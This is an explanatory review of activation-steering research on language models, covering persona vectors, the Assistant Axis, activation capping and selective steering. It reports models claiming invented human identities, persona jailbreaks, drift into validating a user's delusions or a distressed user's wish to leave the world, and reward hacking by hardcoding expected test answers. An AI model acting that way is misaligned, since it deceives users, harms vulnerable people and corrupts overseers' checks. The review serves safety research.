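Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3 8B with two trait vectors at once. Of the 171 pairs they tried, 64 combined well. In 67, one trait dominated the other, and in 40, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when steered alone. In all 40, the model showed neither trait by default. But they applied each vector at its full strength of 2.5, so the combined vector was generally longer than either one. Some of the 40 failures may therefore be incoherence from steering too hard rather than a clash between traits.

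### The Assistant Axis

Each persona vector represents one character trait. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) instead compares whole characters to find where the default assistant lies among them.

The researchers listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and hive, and had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play each one. Every role had five system prompts and 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. They discarded answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, and averaged the activations from the remaining answers to get a vector for each role. They then looked for the main directions in which these vectors differed.

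The first direction was nearly the same in all three models. Roles like evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end, and ghosts, bards and tricksters were at the other. The researchers then placed the default assistant along each direction. On the first, it was only 3% of the way from the evaluator end to the other end, while on the other main directions it was somewhere in the middle. So the biggest difference between the characters these models can play seems to be how much each resembles the assistant.

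The researchers then defined the axis directly:

Assistant Axis = average activation of the default assistant − average of the role vectors

The calculation is much like CAA with every other character as the contrasting example. It gives the best candidate so far for a direction that represents a whole character. But Lu and colleagues say that the assumption of a single linear direction is probably flawed, and that part of the assistant's character may be stored in the model's weights without showing up in the activations.

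The axis also carries associations that a developer may not want. When Lu and colleagues steered the Llama and Gemma base models towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and as friendly, kind and helpful. But Llama described itself less often as creative, curious or open-minded, and Gemma described itself less often as energetic or enthusiastic. If this carries over to finished assistants, steering them too strongly might make them bland.

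### Steering towards and away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis controls identity by giving models 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. They then steered the models away from the assistant and asked questions like "Who are you?" Without steering, models usually accept such a role but still say they are an AI.

When steered moderately, the models began to take on their assigned roles completely. Qwen normally gave its real name when told to act as a debugger, but when steered, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience. When told to act as an economist, the steered model claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma tended to invent names that sounded like software, and Llama invented both human identities and software-like names.

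When pushed to an extreme, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, this happened whatever the prompt was. Qwen's answers also turned strange but still depended partly on the prompt, since the debugger now claimed to pray to "the god of the code".

These results support both sides of the argument about constant pushes. With the same vector at moderate strength, the model took on the persona of a developer or an economist depending on the prompt, so the later layers were clearly still using the context. At high strength, the model responded to very different prompts in much the same manner. But these pushes were away from the assistant character, so they don't show what an exaggerated version of it would look like.

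The tests of steering towards the assistant used jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Without steering, these jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. Steering reduced harmful answers significantly, and the model usually still engaged with the question. When Llama was told to play an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses, it suggested boycotts and reporting violations to regulators instead of sabotage.

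That is a good result for safety, but the model no longer fully played the character it had been given, which may not suit a novelist who wants a convincing villain. The jailbreak test included only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how much legitimate role-play would suffer. Anthropic warns that constantly steering towards the assistant risks hurting a model's capabilities, and it developed activation capping for that reason.

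### How firmly does training hold the model in character?

An unsteered model's position on the axis also changes during a conversation. Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI.

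Where the model's next answer fell on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, which predicted 53% to 77% of the variation. The message predicted only about 10% of the variation in how far the answer moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model in character, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience made it drift.

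Drift can affect values too. When the researchers assigned a role and then made a harmful request, models further from the assistant were more likely to comply, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so the axis measures how assistant-like a character is, not how good it is.

Lu and colleagues conclude that training moves a model to the assistant's region of persona space but "only loosely tethers" it there. The three models they studied were neither the strongest available nor trained to reason at length, so newer assistants may be more stable.

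The drift is also a practical reason to doubt constant steering. A model helping with code is already close to the assistant character, so a constant push is unnecessary there, but the same push may be too weak when the model is talking to a distressed user.

Feng and colleagues had the model set the steering strength before each reply. The model reads a description of its character and the latest message, then picks an adjustment between −2 and 2 for each of the Big Five traits. In one scenario, a food-truck owner with a long queue gets an invitation to join a trade association. The unsteered model answered calmly and politely, while the steered one sounded rushed and overwhelmed, as the scenario required. Across six models, a judge preferred the steered answers 73% to 91% of the time. On MMLU, the models chose adjustments close to zero, and accuracy barely changed.

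The comparison was with unsteered models, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from adapting to context. A constant push towards nervousness might also have made the food-truck owner sound overwhelmed. A fair test would check whether that constant push spoiled the calmer scenes.

### Can a model notice the push and resist it?

If a model could detect that steering had pushed it out of character, it might correct itself. The best evidence comes from *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, in which McKenzie and colleagues steered models off topic. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while steering pushed it towards the topic of body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying, stopped with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and gave a much better explanation. The new answer still contained an irrelevant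 reference to Snell's law of optics.

The model can detect that an answer is off-topic and restart it from the text alone, without detecting the steering. The researchers gave the beginnings of such answers to the same model without steering, as if it had written them itself. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. About 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about half when steering was on. Steering therefore makes the model worse at both detecting and correcting the mistake.

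The improvement after a self-correction is harder to explain. McKenzie and colleagues scored the relevance of the steered model's text at 8.7 when the model started from nothing, 30.4 when it continued from an on-topic passage, and 54.5 after a real self-correction. An on-topic passage therefore accounts for only about half of the improvement. Some of the rest may be a selection effect, because the researchers chose only self-corrections in which the second attempt was better than the first.

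Specific features seem to help the model correct itself. Switching off 26 features linked to self-correction reduced restarts by 25%, while switching off random features of similar strength didn't reduce successful corrections. Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8% of answers. This is further evidence that a steered model can still follow instructions, though most answers stayed uncorrected.

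Training a model to detect steering doesn't make it resistant to it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models to report when someone had added a concept vector to their activations, and to name the concept. Before training, the models detected at most about 8% of the vectors. Afterwards, the best model detected 95.5%, with no false alarms on unsteered prompts.

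In all five models tested for resistance to false answers, steering produced the intended false answer more often in the fine-tuned version than in the original, by 4 to 25 percentage points. Part of this increase is misleading, because the original models often produced gibberish under strong steering, which didn't count as the false answer, while the fine-tuned models stayed fluent. A model can therefore write better text under steering and still give more false answers.

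Both studies steered models towards topics or wrong answers, so we can't assume that a model would resist being made too honest or too agreeable. An overly warm reply may look normal, which would make it harder for a model to detect in its own text than an obvious mistake such as an off-topic paragraph. McKenzie and colleagues also point out that a model can't distinguish helpful from harmful steering, so resistance could interfere with safety measures as well as attacks.

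### Will stronger models be harder to steer?

Steering has to be strong enough that the model doesn't recover from it, but weak enough that the model remains capable. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that if more capable models are better at recovering, the range between these limits will shrink and may eventually disappear.

In one test of this, Gemma 3 models of different sizes were asked what type of bird a caracara is while being steered towards the answer "owl". The correct answer is a falcon. The smaller models could be made to answer "owl" while still solving simple coding problems, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave that answer.

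This test used only three factual questions and five coding problems. Readers reasonably objected that it also used one of the simplest steering methods. Larger models may represent concepts in more complicated shapes, so a straight push would sooner move their activations outside the normal range. If so, a better method might still work. The author thinks false facts may be a special case, because a large model can probably recall a fact in several ways, and describes the post as flagging a possible problem rather than trying to solve it.

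Other evidence is mixed. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* reports that CAA became less effective in larger models, which fits the prediction. In the self-correction study, only the largest model restarted at a substantial rate, but it also differed from the others in training and design. However, Braun and colleagues found that larger models stayed coherent under stronger steering, which would raise the upper end of the range. Lu and colleagues easily changed the identity of a 70-billion-parameter model. Traits and identities may be easier to change than well-known facts.

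### The missing long-conversation test

None of these experiments amplifies a benign trait too far and then tracks the model through a long conversation. Zeng and colleagues scored answers to single questions. Lu and colleagues measured drift in unsteered conversations of at most 15 turns. The sessions in *PERSONA* had eight scenes, and the steering changed with each scene.

A longer conversation could make the exaggeration stronger or weaker. The model's earlier replies are part of its input, so a slightly exaggerated manner in the first few turns could lead to a more exaggerated one later. Or the user's messages could repeatedly return the model to its usual manner, as requests for practical help did in the drift experiments.

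Empathy would be a good trait to test. Models already score highly on it, and exaggerated empathy would probably look like excessive validation, one of the traits that steering raised most in gpt-oss-20b. Researchers could add an empathy vector at several strengths and run conversations of 50 turns or more that move between grief, tax questions and requests for honest criticism. They would need to score identity, values and manner separately from fluency, and check whether the model still becomes less effusive when the subject changes to tax.

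## Can the damage be avoided?

Newer methods can reduce the damage from steering, sometimes to a level that capability tests don't detect. Some steer only on tokens that seem to need it, while others vary the steering from token to token or choose a direction that disturbs fewer other features. Another approach steers the model during training, so nothing has to be added when the model runs. But the better methods often lose some of the intended effect, and the results of those that use a threshold depend on where researchers set it.

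### Pushing only below a threshold

A constant push acts on every token, including those where the model is already behaving well. Lu and colleagues developed activation capping to avoid this. They use the Assistant Axis, the direction that runs from other characters towards the default assistant. At each token, the method compares the activation's component along the axis with a threshold τ:

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

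where v is the axis scaled to length 1. If the component is above τ, the minimum is zero and the activation stays as it was. If the component is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ.

The toy direction (3, 4) from earlier, scaled to length 1, is v = (0.6, 0.8). If the threshold τ is 5, the activation (8, −6), whose component along v is 0, falls 5 short and becomes (8, −6) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (11, −2). The activation (6, 8) has a component of 10, which is above the threshold, so it stays the same. Adding a constant 5 × v would have changed it to (9, 12), and clamping its component to 5 would have changed it to (3, 4).

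Despite its name, the "cap" is a minimum. Replacing min with max in the formula makes it a maximum, which suits a direction that represents an unwanted trait.

To choose τ, the researchers measured the components of 912,000 responses in which the models acted as themselves or as other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. It is also close to the default assistant's average. If ordinary answers are spread evenly around that average, about half of them fall below the threshold, so capping changes them slightly.

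Capping helped only when applied at several layers at once. The best ranges were 8 of Qwen3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80, all past the middle of the network. The researchers tested the models on 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks and four capability benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU Pro (a harder version of MMLU), IFEval and EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering benchmark scores, and some settings slightly improved them.

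The jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time on unsteered models, so roughly a quarter to a third still work after a 60% reduction. The capability result may also be a little optimistic. The researchers compared settings by adding up the changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. They also seem to have reported results on the same questions they used to choose the setting, and Raj showed that settings chosen this way can fail on new questions.

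Lu and colleagues also replayed conversations in which a model had drifted out of character. In one, the user believed they were uncovering a theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it hedged about AI consciousness and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. The user's messages were the same in both versions, so the replays don't show how the conversations would have developed if users had responded to the better replies.

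Capping doesn't seem to prevent role-play altogether. When a jailbreak told Qwen to be a broker of inside information, the capped model still took the role, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives.

### Is capping better than a constant push?

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) provides a direct comparison. Reward hacking means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers gave Qwen3.5 27B programming tasks with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating, for example by writing the expected answers directly into the program. They also gave it the original tasks to check whether it could still program.

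They made a direction from the model's own reasoning by contrasting sentences in which it decided to cheat with sentences in which it declined to. They then either capped the cheating component at a maximum or pushed every reasoning token away from cheating by a constant amount. A third vector came from optimisation: they adjusted it until the model was more likely to write sentences such as "I should not cheat here" and less likely to write the sentences in which it had chosen to cheat. Each figure below comes from 60 runs, two on each of 30 tasks:

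| Intervention | Cheated on corrupted tasks | Submitted honestly on corrupted tasks | Solved original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written rules against cheating | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Capping at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Capping at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Constant push of 4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Constant push of 6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Constant push of 16, optimised vector | 0% | 92% | 82% |

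Both capping and constant addition nearly eliminated cheating. The unsteered model's 75% has a 90% confidence interval of 65% to 83%, so none of the differences in the last column is clear. Capping changed the activations less, as intended, but the experiment doesn't show that this preserved more of the model's ability. The optimised vector trained for capping had the lowest scores on the original tasks, between 63% and 70%.

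Capping may matter more when a constant push is strong enough to do obvious damage, which these apparently weren't. The written rules also worked well, but adding one sentence that told the model to disregard them undid most of the improvement. Meek and colleagues didn't run that test on a steered model, so the result shows a weakness of prompting but not that steering would have done better.

The study also offers some evidence on whether a constant push towards honesty would affect fiction, a question Golden Gate Claude left open. The researchers had the model write short stories in which someone asks the main character a question that would be hard to answer honestly because of the consequences. Pushing the model towards cheating, using a vector taken from programming tasks, made the characters lie more often. Pushing it away from cheating made them lie less often, though this effect was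 smaller. Meek and colleagues used only constant addition in this test, so we don't know whether capping would have left the stories unchanged.

### An English threshold in other languages

A threshold works only if normal activations are on the right side of it. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, checked this for Qwen3 32B by comparing the model's average default activation in each of 31 languages with the capping threshold set in English.

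The average activation was above the threshold in English but below it in all 30 other languages, so an English cap would push the model even when it was answering normally in Spanish or Swahili. The push would generally be largest in languages with little text on the web, where the default activation was furthest from the assistant end of the axis, and capping would act more like the constant push it was meant to replace.

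This doesn't necessarily mean the answers would get worse. Earlier research found that jailbreaks work more often in low-resource languages, and Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model's default in those languages is closer to playing another character. Pushing it further towards the assistant might therefore make it safer. The effect on quality is unknown, because the researchers measured where the activations lie, not what the model writes when they are capped.

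A natural solution would be to set a separate threshold for each language. The direction also varies by language. The cosine between a language's own Assistant Axis and the English one ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, while two separately built English axes had a cosine of 0.97. But when the researchers steered towards the assistant in nine languages, using the language's own axis instead of the English one clearly reduced harmful answers at only one steering strength, by 1.8 percentage points.

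### Moving tokens across a boundary

Another way to limit the steering is to apply it only to tokens that look dishonest. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to separate activations from honest and dishonest responses. The classifier gives a direction v and a boundary m along it. They leave a token alone if its component p along v is above m, and change it in one of two ways if p is below m.

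The first method moves the token to a fixed target s:

h′ = h + (s − p)v, where s = honest average + α × standard deviation

The second reflects the token across the boundary:

h′ = h + 2α(m − p)v

With α = 1, the reflected token ends up as far above the boundary as it was below. Here is an invented case with the boundary at 4, the target at 10 and a mirror α of 1, next to a uniform push of 6:

| Component before | Uniform push | Move to target | Mirror |
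|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The mirror method barely changes tokens just below the boundary, while the target method moves them almost as far as the worst ones.

The researchers used stronger settings than those in this example. To steer Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty, they set the target 36 standard deviations above the average for honest responses. They calculated the standard deviation from whole-response averages, which vary less than single tokens. For the mirror method they used α = 4, which moves a token that is 1 unit below the boundary to 7 units above it. So neither method guarantees that a corrected activation resembles a normal honest one.

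The researchers tested the methods while a malicious system prompt told the model to be dishonest, or dismissive towards people in distress. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the wanted trait and for coherence. They measured MMLU separately, where unsteered Llama scored 82.2%:

| Llama 3.3 70B | Trait | Coherence | MMLU with the same steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honesty:** good prompt | 93 | 95 | – |
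| Malicious prompt | 24 | 94 | – |
| Uniform push | 75 | 89 | about 69% |
| Move to target | 77 | 87 | 65.8% |
| Mirror | 62 | 89 | 78.9% |
| **Compassion:** good prompt | 81 | 94 | – |
| Malicious prompt | 25 | 88 | – |
| Uniform push | 78 | 87 | about 75% |
| Move to target | 75 | 91 | 78.3% |
| Mirror | 71 | 95 | 82.1% |

The mirror method did well on compassion. It scored 7 points lower on the trait than the uniform push, but its text was more coherent and it lost almost nothing on MMLU. The honesty result is harder to interpret. The mirror method lost only 3 points on MMLU, but it also restored much less of the trait than the uniform push did, and a weaker uniform push might have lost as little.

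Moving honesty to a target lowered MMLU scores by about 16 points, slightly more than pushing every token did. Herbster and colleagues found that many of Llama's activations on ordinary questions were below the honesty boundary, so the method "corrected" answers that weren't dishonest. The language problem with capping is similar, since normal activations also fall on the wrong side of a threshold there.

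The results differed again for Qwen3.6 27B, where the target method preserved the model's capability under honesty steering but raised honesty only from 31 to 66, compared with 80 for the uniform push. The best layer was also halfway through the network instead of about a third of the way, so researchers have to search for it again in each model.

The selective methods had a clearer advantage in conversations. Herbster and colleagues had Llama answer five rounds of questions about failures it was supposed to conceal, or talk for ten turns with a simulated user in distress. All three methods restored the wanted trait throughout. But the uniform push produced the most repetition, and it made the text less coherent over time in the conversations with the distressed user. With the uniform push, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by turn nine, while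 it stayed stable with the mirror method and rose modestly with the target method.

This comes close to the long-conversation test that the studies of character lack, but the malicious prompt worked against the steering throughout. The same vector might have made a normally compassionate model excessively sympathetic, which this experiment couldn't show.

### Varying the push as a prompt does

Asking for a trait in the prompt also changes the activations, usually with less damage than a steering vector. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured these changes and tried to reproduce them. They took responses that a model had written under such a prompt, ran the same text through the model without the prompt, and subtracted the activations token by token. The prompt had changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, so adding the same vector at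 every token reproduces its effect poorly.

Their method learns how strongly to push each token from the token's own activation:

h′ = h + α × λ(h) × z, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Here z is the steering direction, α sets the overall strength, and w and b are learned. If w·h + b is 3 for some token, the method adds 3αz at that token, and if it is −2, the method adds nothing. In the version that worked best for personas, training adjusts z, w and b until the steered activations match those produced by the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte kept only examples in which the prompt had worked and the answer was coherent. They built one version that steers a single layer and another that steers all layers. The all-layer version is A-PSR, whose large gains and side effects Yang and colleagues measured.

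To compare methods fairly, they adjusted the strength of each until its answers averaged 80 out of 100 for coherence, then scored how strongly the answers showed the trait:

| Trait score at a coherence of 80 | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector, one layer | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Constant push trained to copy prompts, one layer | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
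| Varying push, one layer | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| Constant push trained to copy prompts, all layers | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| Varying push, all layers | 98.6 | 99.2 | 96.8 |

At a single layer, varying the push by token raised the trait score by about 10 to 12 points over a constant push trained in the same way, but it made almost no difference when the push was applied at all layers. One likely reason is that later layers can redistribute a constant push. Heyman and Vandeputte found that, deeper in the network, its effects came to resemble those of a prompt. Training the vector to copy a prompt and spreading it over many layers therefore seem to matter at least as much as varying its strength.

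At the level of coherence that prompting reached, the varying push across all layers scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 on the three models, while prompting scored 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6. The single-layer version scored well below prompting at that level.

These scores are averages over three unwanted traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating), which the models normally show very little. Honesty or helpfulness would have much less room to increase. Two methods with the same coherence score can also differ in their effects on capability and relevance.

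The method worked less well for formatting instructions, such as answering in a given number of sections. A push along one direction apparently can't reproduce everything a prompt does. But the single-layer version, trained this time to make the desired responses more likely, did help when combined with a prompt. Gemma 2 9B's success rate rose from 85.7% with the prompt alone to 93.1% with both, with almost no change in coherence. In Mistral 7B, the same combination raised success from 61.8% to 85.5% but lowered coherence from 81.5 to 75.5.

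### Choosing where and in which direction to push

The residual stream carries everything the model is processing, so steering it can disturb much more than the intended trait. An alternative is to steer only selected attention heads, the separate units within a layer's attention component. Li and colleagues did this for truthfulness in 2023 with inference-time intervention, which uses linear probes to choose the heads. Izawa and colleagues looked for heads that shape persona and style, and found that steering a few of them kept text more coherent than steering the whole residual stream.

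The heads' output still enters the residual stream, so the later layers still receive an altered input. The change is just narrower.

Researchers can also account for the damage when they make the vector. Xu and colleagues distinguished a model's preference for the wanted answer from its utility. Based on this distinction, they designed SPLIT, a method that trains an intervention to raise preference while keeping utility high. In their experiments, SPLIT preserved more utility than training without that aim, but it could still harm abilities that their measure of utility doesn't capture.

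Nguyen and colleagues approach the same problem through geometry in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*. They look for the push that does the least damage, measured by squared changes along other features, for a given effect on the trait. Suppose a push has two parts, x and y, which contribute equally to honesty, and we need x + y = 2. Suppose also that other features are much more sensitive to x, so that

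damage = 9x² + y²

The obvious push, (1, 1), does 9 + 1 = 10 units of damage. The least damaging push that adds the same amount of honesty is (0.2, 1.8), which does 0.36 + 3.24 = 3.6 units, about a third as much, even though it is longer. So the shortest push isn't always the least damaging, which fits the finding that a small part of a CAA vector can do much of the harm.

A better direction lowers the damage, but doubling the push along it still quadruples the damage, from 3.6 to 14.4 units. The calculation also protects only the features in the damage formula, and it doesn't account for how later layers will respond to an unusual combination of them.

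### Steering during training

Fine-tuning on some data makes a model more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, used steering to prevent this. Their method, preventative steering, adds the vector for the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards.

Adding the unwanted trait during training reduces the pressure on the weights to produce it. Suppose the model's activation has a component of 2 along the sycophancy direction, and training would raise it to 8. If the researchers add 6 during training, the component is already at 8, so the weights need to change less to fit the data. When they remove the 6 afterward, the component returns to about 2, though in practice training may still shift it somewhat.

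Chen and colleagues found that preventative steering limited the growth of the unwanted traits and preserved MMLU scores better than fine-tuning the model normally and subtracting the vector whenever it runs. This is direct evidence that steering during training can harm capability less than steering at run time. That makes sense because the finished model runs without an added vector constantly shifting its activations.

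The evidence is limited. Izawa and colleagues showed that MMLU scores can stay stable while written answers deteriorate badly. The experiments also concern damage from a particular fine-tuning run, so they don't show that the method would make an ordinary assistant more honest. Xu and colleagues' results for LoRA showed that training is also subject to the trade-off.

A developer who steers during training, rather than at inference, also can't adjust the strength for each request and has to return to the earlier weights to undo the change. Lu and colleagues mention preventative steering as a possible alternative to capping but leave it for future work.

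### Is the trade-off gone or only smaller?

If a method had removed the trade-off, we could keep turning it up without losing anything. Meek and colleagues provide a useful check because they used several strengths outside programming. They gave the model 309 written questions that invited it to cheat, and a language model judged whether each answer cheated and whether it was degenerate, meaning unusable. These results are for vectors optimised to make the model say it shouldn't cheat:

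| Intervention | Cheated | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 4% |
| Capping at −15 | 23% | 3% |
| Capping at −25 | 18% | 8% |
| Constant push of 24 | 12% | 6% |
| Constant push of 28 | 6% | 11% |

Stronger settings reduced cheating further, but the share of degenerate answers rose with both methods. Capping had no advantage at these settings, since a cap at −25 left more cheating than a constant push of 24 and produced at least as many degenerate answers. But the milder cap nearly halved cheating with no measurable increase in degenerate answers, which is an improvement for a developer who needs only one good setting.

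If damage grows with the square of the push, selective methods should shift the trade-off in this way. Suppose only one token in five needs correcting, and each correction is as large as the constant push. Intervening only on those tokens does a fifth of the total damage. For the same total damage, each push can be √5, or about 2.2, times as strong. The curve keeps its shape but starts to fall steeply at a higher strength. Much of this advantage disappears if normal tokens also fall below the threshold and get pushed too, which is probably what happened when Herbster and colleagues moved Llama's honesty to a target.

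The mirror method is the best candidate for improving the trade-off between honesty and capability rather than just moving along it. It stayed within about 3 points of normal on MMLU at the settings the researchers chose, and largely preserved scores on all three capability benchmarks across the full range of strengths they tried. But it also restored the least honesty in both models, and we can't tell from these strengths whether it would still preserve capability as well if it restored as much honesty as the uniform push.

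### Can steering make a model better than normal?

Capping at the default assistant's usual level is designed mostly to restore a character rather than improve it. The main experiments on honesty and compassion also tested restoration, since they started from a model that a malicious prompt had corrupted. None of the three steering methods fully restored the model's scores to what they were with a good prompt.

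Other interventions improved on the model's normal behavior. Qwen3.5 cheated on 27% of the corrupted programming tasks without a malicious prompt or special training, and several interventions reduced this to zero in 60 runs. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, Herbster and colleagues raised Llama's honesty from 53.6% to 75.5% with the mirror method and 81.2% with the target method. The uniform push reached 77.1%, so the gain didn't require selective steering.

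The ordinary model had plenty of room to improve in these cases, so they don't conflict with Zeng and colleagues' finding that steering adds little to traits a model already shows strongly. A model that is honest in everyday conversation can still lie under pressure, and steering may reduce that lying without much changing its everyday honesty.

Honesty steering can also make a misaligned model more honest without fully restoring its alignment. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions as well. Its honesty score on MASK fell from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering with the target method raised it to 79.4%. Fine-tuning had also raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, and steering reduced it only to 24.2%.

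Lost capability can look like improved alignment. In a version of *Among Us*, a game in which impostors win by deceiving the other players, the researchers steered only the impostors towards honesty. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. The researchers attribute this to honesty, arguing that neither method measurably reduces capability. But the target method had lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points, so some of the impostors steered with it may simply have played worse. The mirror method's result is more convincing because that method lowered the score by only about 3 points.

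Some damage is acceptable if the model doesn't have to be useful afterwards. Herbster and colleagues gave their honesty vector to an automated investigator looking for hidden behaviours that other researchers had trained into a model. The investigator found the hidden behaviour in 83% to 91% of cases, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. An auditor can still use a poorly worded confession, so strong steering may be more practical for inspecting models than for deploying them.
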